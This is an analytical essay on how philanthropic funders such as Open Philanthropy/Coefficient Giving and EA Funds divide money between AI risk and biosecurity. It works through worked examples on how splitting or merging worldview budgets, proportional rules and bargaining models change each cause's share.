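According to Karnofsky, long-termist work had received about 30% of the funding allocated by the end of 2022, compared with the 50% or more that Open Philanthropy had expected in 2018. For the new bar, he assumed a final share of 30% to 50%. He called this conservative and said a longer review might raise the share above half.

The two figures are compatible. A funder that has given away a tenth of its money, with 30% of that tenth going to long-termist work, can still reach 50% overall by giving such work 52% of the rest. But 30% is the better guide to what AI and biosecurity had to share in those years.

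In the three years that Simnegar singled out, most of the long-termist money went to AI, so AI must also have received more than half of the combined funding for AI and biosecurity.

The evidence for the whole period is weaker. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2014, or 12% of all its grants, with roughly $46 million in 2023. These figures imply total giving of $2.8 billion, far below the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving now reports, so they are probably out of date or omit a lot.

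The wiki's figure of 12% of all giving for AI and Karnofsky's 30% for long-termist work allow a rough estimate of how money was divided between AI and biosecurity. Together they imply that AI received 40% of the long-termist money. That would also be AI's share of the two-cause total if biosecurity had received all the rest, but some of the rest paid for community growth, so AI's share must have been higher. If half of the rest went to work of that kind, biosecurity received 9% of all giving and AI's share of the two-cause total was 12/21, or about 57%. Karnofsky's figure stops at the end of 2022 and the wiki's does not, so the estimate can't be much more precise than 40% to 60%.

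The split between AI and biosecurity could change a lot depending on how cross-cutting grants are counted. Coefficient Giving says its cross-cutting fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, more than the wiki counts for AI. The fund pays for research fellowships, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, among other things. If three-quarters of that money in effect supported AI work, counting it there would add $300 million to AI's total and nearly double it. If the people trained with it mostly went to work on pandemics, there would be a stronger case for counting it under biosecurity.

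Some biosecurity money falls outside the catastrophic-risk budget. In 2018 Open Philanthropy was supporting a significant amount of scientific research aimed mainly at reducing pandemic risk, which it hoped would also build up its science programme. Counting only grants labelled as biosecurity will miss any pandemic research funded through the science programme.

Spending on a cause can also be less than the money available for it. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for one kind of work on catastrophic risk from AI, but that years of searching had found only a few grants that met the bar for funding. A low total may therefore reflect a shortage of good proposals rather than a low opinion of the cause.

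### Three funds since November 2025

Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" before it changed its own name. It wanted room to fund work on the best outcomes AI might bring, and to correct the impression that it opposed AI or technology in general. It said that it still found extinction through loss of control over AI frighteningly plausible, and that the vast majority of its AI grants would still aim to prevent catastrophe.

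AI fits slightly awkwardly in a budget now named for catastrophic risk. Some AI grants aim to make the future good as well as safe. Long-termists have good reason to care about both, so these grants fit the original long-termist category. They fit less easily under a heading that refers only to risk, and biosecurity has no obvious equivalent to them.

Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds in November 2025. Three of them cover catastrophic risks: Navigating Transformative AI, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, and the cross-cutting Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. Each has its own page, with a list of donors who agree to be named. Coefficient Giving also replaced its central grants database with a set of featured grants for each fund, which will make it harder for outsiders to compare causes each year.

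Donors can now give to biosecurity without giving to AI. When Coefficient Giving announced this change, it accepted that its partners might divide their money differently from the way it thought best. The effect on the totals depends on how Good Ventures responds. Suppose Good Ventures plans to give $300 million to AI and $200 million to biosecurity, and a new donor adds $50 million for biosecurity alone. If Good Ventures keeps to its plan, AI's share falls from 60% to about 55%. If it wants to keep the old proportions, it can move $30 million of its own money from biosecurity to AI, and the new donor will have indirectly paid for AI work.

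It is unclear whether the three funds still share a single catastrophic-risk budget. Coefficient Giving describes the cross-cutting fund as a complement to the other two, without mentioning a shared total in that description. The zero-sum decisions that Berger mentioned in March 2026 suggest that someone still divides some of the money across funds. He might have meant that Coefficient Giving first sets a sum for catastrophic risk and then splits it, or that every fund negotiates for a share of the overall budget. Under the first arrangement, a dollar that biosecurity loses probably goes to AI, while under the second it could go to malaria nets.

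### AI money in the global health budget

In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI". It expected to spend $10 million to $30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, and accepted applications until 21 August. Grants could be anywhere from under $100,000 to over $1 million. Spending $30 million would equal about two-thirds of what Longterm Wiki counts for AI safety in 2023, but only about 1.5% of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away in 2026.

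The programme was meant to ensure that advances in AI improve people's health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. This has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe. Applicants might study how these countries could adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets, what rules and clinical trials would bring new AI-enabled medicines to people who usually miss out, or how funders should revise their cost-effectiveness estimates. Coefficient Giving ruled out proposals that only build AI tools for particular health problems.

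None of these examples would make an AI system easier to control or stop anyone from using one to design a pathogen. If the test is whether money reduces AI risk, most of this money should not count towards AI's total. There is a little overlap, because the call also covers new organisations that help governments prepare for disruption from AI, and a government that prepares for lost jobs may learn lessons useful in a worse emergency.

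The global health side was paying people to plan for a world transformed by AI, which is surprising because near-termists are supposed to differ from others partly in their distrust of speculation about the future. This supports the idea that the timing of AI is a factual question that people with any worldview can consider. A near-termist who expects AI to disrupt poor countries within ten years has good reason to prepare for it, even without caring about the far future.

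Similar proposals could also be judged by different standards. If a think tank wants to advise governments on AI and employment, its chances of funding may depend on whether it applies to the health team, which will ask how much the work would improve people's lives, or to the AI team, which will mostly ask whether it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### A fund that kept AI and dropped biosecurity

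In 2026 EA Funds, which pools donations for causes popular in effective altruism, announced the closure of its Long-Term Future Fund, which it is replacing with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made over 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. For now, the new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI.

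EA Funds explained that it currently sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has limited expertise in them. Neither reason is about values, so a long-termist who judges every grant by its effect on the far future could agree with both and still want someone else to fund biosecurity. Open Philanthropy made a similar decision in 2015, when it chose its causes partly by whom it could hire, but the EA Funds decision went against biosecurity.

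The new fund is also broader than its predecessor's name might suggest, since it will consider work on digital sentience and on helping a future with AI flourish as well as survive, though it expects such grants to be a small minority. EA Funds has in effect defined the fund by a technology, while Coefficient Giving's old heading was defined by a type of disaster. The fund's scope therefore includes digital minds, which arguably fell outside the old heading, but not an engineered virus made without AI, which the old heading covered.

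EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* is much smaller than Coefficient Giving. It started with about $1 million and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds. But EA Funds expects far more money to come from elsewhere. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes made from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going towards making the transition to advanced AI go well.

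If she is even roughly right, new money for AI would matter for biosecurity too. The collapse of FTX reduced funding in both fields, whereas this money would increase it only in AI. Other donors would fund the best AI grants, so the next dollar there would do less good, and a funder who compares the two causes on one metric should move money to biosecurity.

EA Funds instead expects a shortage of organisations able to use the money. Because these take time to build, it wants donors to spend more on new AI projects now. Coefficient Giving made a similar argument when it increased its support for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, partly because it expected other donors to follow. The choice between AI and biosecurity for the next dollar may then depend on whether it pays for a grant the new donors would have made anyway or for an organisation they will later want to fund.

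## When splitting or merging budgets changes the shares

Under many ways of dividing money, the combined total that AI risk and biosecurity receive depends on whether they share one budget or have one each.

Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.5 in the long-termist worldview, 0.3 in the near-termist, human-centric one and 0.2 in the near-termist, animal-inclusive one. Then she decides that long-termists disagree enough to count as two worldviews, and gives each a credence of 0.25. She is exactly as confident in long-termism as she was before, but the money it gets may change:

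| How she divides the money | Long-termist share, three worldviews | Long-termist share, four worldviews |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to credence | 50% | 50% |
| Equally | 33.3% | 50% |
| By the square root of credence | 41.5% | 50.1% |
| By the square of credence | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Everything to the likeliest worldview | 100% | 0% |

A funder might use square roots to protect less plausible worldviews, or squares to favour the most plausible one. The last row is My Favourite Theory applied to a budget. After the split, the near-termist, human-centric worldview is the most plausible, at 0.3, so it gets the whole budget.

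### Why only proportional shares survive a split

The first four rules in the table give each worldview a weight that depends on its credence, then divide the money in proportion to the weights. Write w(p) for the weight of a worldview with credence p, and assume that weights are never negative. Let R be the total weight of all the other worldviews. A worldview with credence q + r gets this share of the money:

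w(q + r) / [w(q + r) + R]

If the funder splits it into two worldviews with credences q and r, together they get:

[w(q) + w(r)] / [w(q) + w(r) + R]

Both fractions have the form x / (x + R), which rises with x as long as R is above zero, so they are equal only if w(q) + w(r) = w(q + r). For splitting never to matter, this must hold for every q and r.

Only weights proportional to credence meet this condition. Let k be the weight of a 1% credence. Thirty such credences add up to 30%, so a 30% credence must have a weight of 30k. Ten credences of 0.1% add up to 1%, so each must have a weight of k/10. The same reasoning shows that weight is proportional to credence for every credence that is a ratio of whole numbers. Any other credence lies between two such ratios, which can be as close together as one likes. Weights cannot fall as credence rises, because w(q + r) equals w(q) + w(r) and w(r)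 isn't negative. The weight of the credence in between must therefore lie between the weights of the two ratios, however close they are, so it is proportional too.

When the weights of the parts add up to more than the weight of the whole, as with square roots, splitting a worldview increases its total budget, and merging worldviews reduces their combined budget. Squares have the opposite effect.

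This proof covers only rules that give each worldview a weight based on its own credence. A more general result comes from economists' work on bankruptcy. When a bankrupt firm cannot pay all its debts, creditors might try to get more by pooling their claims or by dividing them among invented creditors. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove that if there are at least three potential claimants, only the proportional rule meets three conditions: it pays out exactly the sum available, it satisfies a mild limit on how erratic payments can be, and it never changes what two claimants receive in total when they merge, or what one receives when it splits in two. The theorem applies directly to a funder if worldviews are treated as creditors and credences as debts.

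In one of their examples, three creditors are owed 1, 3 and 3, and there are 6 units to share. A rule that pays everyone as equally as possible, but never more than they are owed, gives them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the larger creditors transfers one unit of its claim to the smallest, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and everyone receives 2. The two creditors involved in the transfer now get 4 between them instead of 3.5. Under the proportional rule, they would get 24/7, or about 3.4, with or without the transfer.

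Completely equal division passes this test, because moving claims among the same three people doesn't change what anyone receives. It fails only when the number of claimants can change. A funder who gives every worldview the same amount can ignore arguments about which is more plausible, but she has to be very careful about how many she lists.

Creditors split their claims on purpose, whereas a foundation's staff may redraw a boundary for good reasons and move money by accident.

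### Where the credences come from

Proportional shares are only as stable as the credences they are based on. In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered having interested staff enter their own credences in a spreadsheet, which would report figures such as the median. If medians set the shares, splitting or merging budgets can still change them, even when each person's credences are consistent.

Suppose three staff members have credences of 60%, 50% and 40% in long-termism, so the median is 50%. When someone splits long-termism into two versions, they divide their credences like this:

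- Ana gives 60% to the first version and nothing to the second.
- Ben gives nothing to the first and 50% to the second.
- Chloe gives 20% to each.

Each version now has a median of 20%. If the medians for the two near-termist worldviews are still 30% and 20%, the four medians add up to 90%, and long-termism's share falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44.4%.

Averaging avoids this, since the average credences in the two versions are 26.7% and 23.3%, which add up to 50%. Ju and colleagues show that this is not a coincidence. Their results also cover pooling forecasts, where a weighted average gives the same answer when several possibilities are treated as one.

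Changing the list might also change the credences. In experiments, Craig Fox and colleagues, and Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, found that people divide money differently depending on how the options are listed, which is called partition dependence. Suppose a staff member would give long-termism 50% on reflection, but her answer moves halfway towards an equal split across the list she sees. If the list has three worldviews, she gives long-termism 41.7%. If it has four because long-termism is split into two versions, she gives those versions 50% in total. Under the proportional rule, long-termism's share of the budget would rise by the same 8.3 percentage points. A funder could check for this by giving some staff the short list and others the long one.

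Proportional shares also do nothing to stop exaggeration. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, find that when claimants can overstate what they are owed, the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim is free and each extra dollar of false claim costs the claimant at least a dollar. Programme officers face no such penalty for inflating their credences. This matters less if they care more about accuracy than about the size of their own programme, but a funder who relies on their credences is trusting that they do.

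### Stakes, deals and minimum allocations

From the start, Open Philanthropy wanted to divide its money based on not only its credence in each worldview but also how much was at stake under each, what deals the worldviews might make if they were people, and its own practical needs. Each of these additional factors can be included without making the shares change when a budget is split, but only in some forms.

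The simplest way to include stakes is to multiply them by credence. In Open Philanthropy's example, one worldview has 80% credence and the other has 20%, but the second has grants 1,000 times as good. Their weights are 0.8 and 200, so the less likely worldview gets 99.6% of the money. Splitting that worldview doesn't change its total share, even if its two versions have different stakes. If each version has 10% credence, and one has grants 1,900 times as good and the other 100 times, their weights are 190 and 10, which still add up to 200.

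But Open Philanthropy wanted a less extreme result, and reducing the effect of stakes can make the shares depend again on how worldviews are divided. If the funder multiplies credence by the square root of the stakes, the less likely worldview gets 88.8%. Splitting it into two versions with the same stakes leaves that share unchanged, but if their stakes are 1,900 and 100, their combined share falls to 87.0%. If she instead takes the square root of credence times stakes, splitting the worldview into two identical halves raises its share from 94.1% to 95.7%.

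A safer compromise is to divide half the money by credence and use the default approach for the other half. The default approach adds up a grant's expected value across all worldviews, so it doesn't matter how finely the funder divides them. In the opening example, long-termism would get 25% of the total from the first half and, if its grants ranked highest, 50% from the second, whether it counted as one worldview or two. But the second half requires a common unit, and the funder may have set up buckets because she didn't have one.

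The effect of a deal between worldviews can depend on how many worldviews are counted. Open Philanthropy imagined a deal in which long-termists might get more money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century turned out to be high, and near-termists might get more if it was low. If the deal moves ten percentage points to long-termists as a group, splitting the group doesn't change the total, but if it moves ten points to each long-termist worldview, listing two of them takes twice as much from everyone else.

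A similar problem affects Open Philanthropy's idea of rewarding worldviews whose opportunities prove surprisingly good. Suppose grants against one danger turn out 20% better than expected and grants against another turn out 20% worse. If a single long-termist bucket funds both equally, the differences cancel out and its budget isn't adjusted. If each danger has its own bucket, the first gets a bonus, and the total stays the same only if the second is cut by the same amount.

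Open Philanthropy also mentioned a method called minimax relative concession. A worldview's concession is the fraction it loses of the most it could have received, and the funder chooses the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. If three worldviews each value only their own budget, each gets a third of the money, whatever its credence. Listing long-termism twice doesn't change the shares if both versions favor the same grants, because one budget satisfies both. If they favor different grants, each of the four worldviews gets a quarter, and long-termism's combined share rises to 50%.

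Minimum allocations are the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a funder divides money by credence but guarantees every worldview at least 15%. The animal-inclusive view has a credence of 20%, so it is already above the minimum. If she splits it into separate views about farmed and wild animals, at 10% each, the guarantee raises both to 15%, and animals now get 30% in total.

Open Philanthropy avoided this mistake when it split its 10% minimum for straightforward charity. It set aside 5% of each year's giving for such work and another 5% of all its money to spend whenever it would do the most good, so the total stayed at 10%. Redrawing other boundaries could change how much it had to add to the other buckets' giving, but could not push the total below 10%.

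### Bargaining between worldviews

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves give a more formal account of how moral theories might bargain. For each theory, they measure how much better an option is than what would happen without an agreement, and raise that gain to the power of the credence in that theory. They multiply the results and choose the option with the largest product. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to predict or recommend agreements between people.

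Suppose long-termism and two other worldviews, with credences of 50%, 30% and 20%, are dividing a pot of money. Each values only its own share, and nobody gets anything without an agreement. If their shares are x, y and z, bargaining maximizes x^0.5 × y^0.3 × z^0.2, which is largest when each share equals the worldview's credence. Splitting long-termism into two identical copies with 25% credence each changes nothing, because x^0.25 × x^0.25 equals x^0.5. The standard bargaining solution leaves out the credences and maximizes x × y × z, which gives each worldview a third. Adding a second copy of long-termism changes that product to x² × y × z, which gives long-termism half.

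The protection covers only identical copies. Consider a funder who divides her credence equally between two views:

- A long-termist view values a dollar for AI safety and a dollar for biosecurity equally, and gives malaria nets no value.
- A near-termist view prefers nets, but thinks a dollar for biosecurity does half as much good as a dollar for nets. It gives AI safety no value.

Bargaining sends the whole pot to biosecurity, because that achieves all the value possible on the long-termist view and half the value possible on the near-termist view. If the long-termist view is replaced with two views at 25% each, one valuing only AI safety and the other only biosecurity, the best agreement becomes 25% for AI safety, 50% for biosecurity and 25% for nets. The two catastrophic risks then fall from 100% of the money to 75%. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the new views do disagree about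 something, but a funder could not claim that splitting the long-termist view was only bookkeeping.

She could instead give each view its own money before any bargaining starts. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes a similar approach, where agents representing moral theories receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health, who might give 60% of her donations to that cause. Splitting a view then leaves its total starting budget unchanged, although the deals that follow may still depend on who the parties are.

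Cotton-Barratt and Greaves found two weaknesses in their own model that matter for a funder. One is that it treats splitting a budget as no better than a lottery for the whole budget, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its credence. They doubted that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin. If returns diminish, the lottery does worse than splitting, but then a funder who maximised expected value would also have a reason to split. In the published version of the paper, they call it an open question whether their model or maximising expected value is the better approach.

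The other weakness is that the result depends on which decisions the parties bargain over together. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on preventing extinction. She is equally divided between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense view, under which the killing matters much more. Under the model, she should toss a coin for each choice if she treats them separately. If she treats them as one choice, she should fund extinction work and not kill, which is almost as good under each theory as that theory's best combination. A funder who sets budgets one year at a time may miss good compromises in the same way.

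### Gains from trade

Nuño Sempere made a similar objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023). He argued that a funder who gives each cause a fixed amount every year will miss trades that would leave every cause better off.

Suppose this year's animal grants are unusually good. Moving $1 million from the human budget to the animal budget would gain 10 units of good for animals and lose 2 units for people. Next year the human grants are better, so moving $1 million back would gain 6 units for people and lose 4 for animals. By making both transfers, the funder gains 6 units for animals and 4 for people without having to decide how much an animal is worth.

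If she refuses both transfers, her choices are hard to justify at any exchange rate. Refusing the first makes sense only if a unit for animals is worth at most 0.2 units for people, while refusing the second makes sense only if it is worth at least 1.5.

One reader replied that the problem comes from setting a fixed budget each year, and would also affect a funder with a single worldview. It disappears if each worldview can save for future years or borrow from its own future budget. In the example, the animal side could borrow $1 million from next year's budget and the human side could save $1 million for next year, with the same effect as the two transfers. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan already let buckets save money for better opportunities, although it also aimed for fairly stable yearly budgets so that specialists could plan.

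The same reader liked the idea of trade between worldviews but saw a danger in it. If people worried about AI become more alarmed every year, they might keep borrowing from the farm animal budget and promising to repay it when they feel calmer. The separate budget is supposed to protect animals in case the worry about AI is completely wrong. The borrowers could commit in advance to predictions whose outcomes would make them more or less alarmed, but working these out would take a lot of new thinking.

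Sempere preferred to estimate the relative value of grants in different causes, then equalise the value of the last dollar across causes and years. He disliked negotiated exchange rates because they depend on things like how stubborn each side is. He acknowledged that the estimates he wanted did not yet exist, and that existing ones were especially crude for speculative long-term causes, but thought a large foundation could improve them for less than $10 million. Critics answered that his approach assumes a donor already has one consistent set of values to measure, when she may have several that conflict.

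He also imagined a world with only one koala left, where a fixed animal budget would all go to the koala. Another reader pointed out that this objection applies to budgets for causes but not to a budget for the animal-inclusive worldview. People matter under that worldview too, so the money would go to helping them once good ways to help animals ran out.

A more practical reply was that charities need steady funding. If money for animals went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million, few organisations could survive long enough to use the $300 million. Sempere accepted this and suggested rebalancing every few years. That seems sensible and would capture many of the gains, as long as good opportunities last more than a year or two.

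His objection gives a funder a reason not to divide budgets unnecessarily, even if she sets them by credence. Splitting a 50% budget into two 25% budgets leaves the total unchanged, but she can no longer move money freely to whichever has better grants.

### Diminishing returns and the number of fields

A funder who has a common unit can ignore credence shares and look for the division that does the most good. Under diminishing returns, that division depends on how many separate fields there are.

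In Karnofsky's example, one of ten options is five times as good as each of the others. Spreading the budget evenly yields 14 units and concentrating it yields 10, though neither is the best possible division.

Suppose that ten times the money does twice the good at every scale. A field's output is then proportional to its funding raised to the power of 0.301, because 10^0.301 is 2. The best division is the one where an extra dollar does equal good everywhere, which happens when the strong option gets ten times as much as each of the others. The extra funding doubles its output per unit of quality, and it is five times as good, so it produces ten times as much as each of the others. Because its output and funding are both ten times as large, an extra dollar does the same good there as elsewhere. The strong option should therefore get 10 parts out of 19, or 52.6% of the money, and the total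 yield is about 15.7 units.

Now suppose the strong option is really two fields, each five times as good as each of the other options and each with its own diminishing returns. Each field should get 10 parts out of a new total of 29, so together they get 69.0% of the budget. The yield rises to about 21.0 units because the funder has more good opportunities than she thought.

Whether two kinds of work are one field or two is an empirical question. They are two fields if spending on one doesn't affect the opportunities in the other, and closer to one if they compete for the same few researchers.

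A funder can split a single field into two budgets without distorting the division of money, but she has to lower the yield she assigns to each half. Doubling the money in the strong field raises its yield from 5 to about 6.2, so each half should count as 3.1 units at the standard level of funding. If she counts each half as 5, she will give the field 69.0% of the money when it should get 52.6%.

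The number of fields matters even more when the funder knows little about which is best. Karnofsky suggested that one unknown option of the ten might turn out to be worth 1,000 units and another nothing. The apparently best option is then only slightly better than the rest in expectation, at 104 units against 100.8, and should get just over 10% of the money. If that option is really two fields, and each of the eleven fields is equally likely to be the 1,000-unit one, the two should get about 19% between them. The best division here is close to an equal split, so the number of fields affects it almost as much as it would affect an equal split.

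In Karnofsky's original case, though, miscounting the fields does little harm. A funder who treats one strong field as two gets about 15.5 units of good instead of 15.7, and one who treats two as one gets about 20.8 instead of 21.0. Either mistake moves about 16% of the budget but reduces the good done by only about 1%, because near the best division an extra dollar does almost the same amount of good in any field.

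## What AI would receive if the boundaries were redrawn

A hypothetical funder gives away $1 billion a year, divided into equal buckets for the three worldviews of 2018. She spends the long-termist bucket only on AI risk and biosecurity, with 70% going to AI risk. AI risk therefore gets 23.3% of her total giving (70% of a third), and biosecurity gets 10%. Open Philanthropy never worked this way. It rejected equal shares, and its long-termist money also paid for training and community growth. But equal shares make the effect of a boundary easy to see, because adding or removing one bucket changes the size of all the others.

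Suppose she decides that Open Philanthropy should not have merged the long-termists who count animals with those who do not. She then has four buckets of 25%, two of them long-termist. If both still give 70% of their money to AI, AI's share of the total rises to 35%.

She could reach the same figure by merging the two near-termist worldviews instead, which leaves two buckets of 50%. The reasons for the two changes have little in common. She would split the long-termists if she believed they disagree too much to share a budget, and merge the near-termists if she believed people and hens can be compared on one metric. If she makes both changes, two of her three buckets are long-termist and AI gets 46.7%, twice its original share.

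AI can also lose money this way. If she keeps the original three buckets and adds a second animal bucket, perhaps because she thinks wild animals raise different questions from farmed ones, AI's share falls to 17.5%. AI then receives $58 million a year less, although her opinion of its grants hasn't changed.

### A bucket for each threat

She might instead give AI and biosecurity separate buckets, perhaps because she thinks a cautious donor can accept forecasts of pandemics but not forecasts about AI. Each of the four buckets then gets 25%. AI's share rises only slightly, from 23.3%, while biosecurity's rises from 10%. These gains come from the two near-termist worldviews, which each fall from 33.3% to 25%.

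AI gains from the split only if it had less than three-quarters of the joint bucket. If it had a fraction *a* of that bucket, it received *a*/3 of the total before the split and receives 1/4 afterwards. For example, if AI had 90% of the joint bucket, the split would cut its share of the total from 30% to 25%. The same condition applies to biosecurity, so both causes gain if AI had between a quarter and three-quarters of the joint bucket.

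The threshold also depends on how many other buckets there are. With *n* buckets before the split, AI gains only if it received less than *n*/(*n* + 1) of the joint bucket. If the funder has already merged her near-termist worldviews, *n* is 2 and the threshold is two-thirds. AI's 70% now exceeds the threshold, so a separate bucket would reduce its share of the total from 35% to 33.3%.

Someone who wants more money for AI should therefore be cautious about asking for a separate AI budget. In the original example, AI would receive much more money if the funder kept the two long-termist worldviews separate.

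The 70% figure is invented. Rough evidence on past grants suggests that AI received 40% to 60% of the two causes' combined funding, and one estimate is 57%. At 57%, AI would gain more from the split than it would at 70%, rising from 19.0% of the total to 25%, while biosecurity would rise from 14.3% to 25%. AI would gain if its past share was anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Coefficient Giving has a third catastrophic-risk fund, for cross-cutting work. If a funder split its money equally among these three buckets and the two near-termist ones, each would get 20%, and AI's own bucket would be smaller than its original 23.3%. But if three-quarters of the cross-cutting money in effect supported AI, AI would receive 20 + 15 = 35% in total, so the size of its own bucket would understate its funding.

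AI can also receive money from a near-termist bucket. If the funder spends 10% of her human-centric bucket on reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive today, AI's share rises by 3.3 percentage points to 26.7%, which is more than it would get from a bucket of its own. The 2026 call for proposals on global health and AI came from the near-termist side of Coefficient Giving, although most of the work it invited would not reduce AI risk.

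The table below gives AI's share of all giving in each case. In the last column, the buckets are proportional to credence instead of equal, with credences of 50% in long-termism, 30% in the human-centric view and 20% in the animal-inclusive one.

| Boundaries | AI, equal buckets | Biosecurity, equal buckets | AI, equal buckets, if it takes 57% of the joint bucket | AI, shares by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
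| Three worldviews | 23.3% | 10% | 19.0% | 35% |
| Two long-termist worldviews kept apart | 35% | 15% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Two near-termist worldviews merged | 35% | 15% | 28.6% | 35% |
| Second animal bucket | 17.5% | 7.5% | 14.3% | 35% |
| Separate AI and biosecurity buckets | 25% | 25% | 25% | Depends on how she divides the 50% |
| Three worldviews, with 10% of the human-centric bucket going to AI | 26.7% | 10% | 22.4% | 38% |

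### What changes when credence sets the shares

Under proportional shares, the first four rows are identical. As the proof about splitting implies, long-termism gets 50% of the money whether the funder lists it once or twice, and regardless of how many animal buckets she has. AI receives 70% of that 50%.

The proof does not determine how she should divide the 50% between separate AI and biosecurity buckets, which have no credences of their own. If she divides the money equally, AI falls from 35% to 25%. If she divides it 70 to 30 in AI's favor, AI stays at 35%, but she is still comparing the two causes as she did when they shared a bucket.

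AI grants from the human-centric bucket also count toward AI's total. They now add 3 percentage points, because AI gets 10% of a bucket that holds 30% of the budget. This is a real change in what she funds, so no rule about boundaries ought to remove it.

Proportional shares also preserve only a worldview's total, so a cause can still gain or lose money. Suppose the two long-termist worldviews spend differently once they are separated. The human-centric one gives 70% to AI, as the joint bucket did, while the animal-inclusive one gives AI only 40% because it wants to influence how future civilisations treat animals. With a quarter of the total budget each, they give AI 17.5% + 10% = 27.5% of it. The same split therefore lowers AI's share from 35% if the funder divides by credence, but raises it from 23.3% if she uses equal buckets.

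### Chappell's replacement for the three worldviews

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) wanted to replace the worldviews. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, he argued that the near-termist, human-centric bucket has no adequate philosophical foundation. As he saw it, people usually separate the worldviews by asking whether a being's species matters in itself and whether only present beings count. He found neither question especially uncertain. A near-termist who gives equal weight to equal suffering across species may also have to put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people, which most supporters of global health don't intend.

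He thought the real attraction of global health was that it stays close to common sense, and that its strongest justification lies in its "flow-through effects". These are indirect benefits, such as the useful work that a child saved from malaria may later do. He proposed three new categories:

- "Pure suffering reduction" would justify work on animal welfare. It would also cover anaesthesia for fetuses, even though fetuses are human.
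- "Reliable global capacity growth" would justify global health and development, because healthier and more productive people are better able to solve whatever problems the future brings.
- "High-impact long-shots" would justify work on existential risk and other targeted attempts to improve the distant future.

A funder's choice between them would depend partly on how much she trusts explicit estimates of expected value. If she trusts those estimates enough, she will favour the long-shots. If not, she must compare the full value of improving human lives, including indirect benefits, with the value of relieving suffering. She would favour pure suffering reduction only if she distrusts the long-shots and also doubts that improving human lives has much indirect value.

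This would change which causes compete for the same funding. Care for the elderly and the dying adds little to humanity's future capacity, so it would compete with work on animals. If someone found a reliable way to raise birth rates, it might compete with malaria nets.

Chappell called the scheme radical in theory but conservative in practice, but commenters disputed that it was conservative in practice. One argued that a funder who really wanted capacity growth would choose whom to help by how much they could contribute, and so would probably give up on those in extreme poverty. On this view, the funder would also spend more on education, and would either stop concentrating on preventing infant deaths or start trying to raise fertility.

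Chappell replied that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the lower cost outweighs differences in what people go on to contribute. He considered preventing infant deaths an extremely cheap way to add capacity, and he knew of no proven, cheap way to raise fertility. He recalled that GiveWell had looked into education early on but gave up because it found no promising programmes. The commenter still thought the proposal amounted to ending global health work and starting something else. Lower costs are a good reason to work in poor countries, but within a poor country, a funder who cares about capacity would often choose different patients from one who values every life equally.

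Another commenter said many people fund global health mainly because they think saving a human life is valuable in itself, and any later benefits are usually a bonus. Chappell doubted that most people's motives were coherent, and saw no sensible way to value saving a life beyond the good it does the person saved. He saw no reason for a separate bucket, since health economists already measure longer lives and better lives on one scale.

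A commenter raised a different objection to his appeal to common sense. The commenter argued that common sense deserves trust when some process has selected the methods that work. For example, traditional methods of preparing manioc, a root crop, remove cyanide even though the people who developed them could not test for it. The commenter could think of no similar selection process for charitable giving. This seems right, and it weakens the idea that global health deserves protection even if nobody can find a good argument for it.

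The most serious objection is that Chappell's two questions are largely empirical, which he regarded as an advantage. If they are, a funder could assign probabilities to the possible answers and compare everything on one metric, as Open Philanthropy wanted to do for animal consciousness. The commenter who raised this objection thought the boundaries should fall where people differ about morality or attitudes to risk. For example, a donor who hates the thought that her gift may achieve nothing might prefer malaria nets to AI safety, even if she accepts every estimate in favour of AI safety. More evidence about AI would not change her mind, so her disagreement with other donors is a better candidate for a boundary.

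### Where AI and biosecurity would fall

In Chappell's scheme, AI risk belongs with the long-shots, but biosecurity is harder to place. He called pandemic preparedness a "solid intermediate cause area", with more robust benefits than AI work but a lower expected value. He could see a case for dividing speculative causes into moderate and extreme ones, which might separate AI from biosecurity.

He gave no shares. When a reader asked how the scheme would affect funding, he answered that he did not know enough about the facts, and that the clearest implication was a need for more research on flow-through effects. Some shares follow if one assumes equal buckets and no long-shots other than AI and biosecurity:

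- If AI and biosecurity share the long-shots bucket and AI takes 70% of it, AI gets 23.3% of the total, exactly as before.
- If biosecurity moves to capacity growth, AI has the long-shots bucket to itself and gets 33.3%. Biosecurity has to compete with malaria nets for its money.
- If the funder creates separate buckets for moderate and extreme speculation, with biosecurity alone in one and AI alone in the other, each gets 25%.

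In the second case AI gains ten points because the funder has decided that pandemic work is reliable. Proportional shares would not prevent this. If she has 50% credence in the long-shots category and moves biosecurity out of it, AI's share rises from 35% to 50% unless she lowers that credence too. The proof about splitting applies only when a funder divides a worldview, so it doesn't cover moving a cause from one worldview to another.

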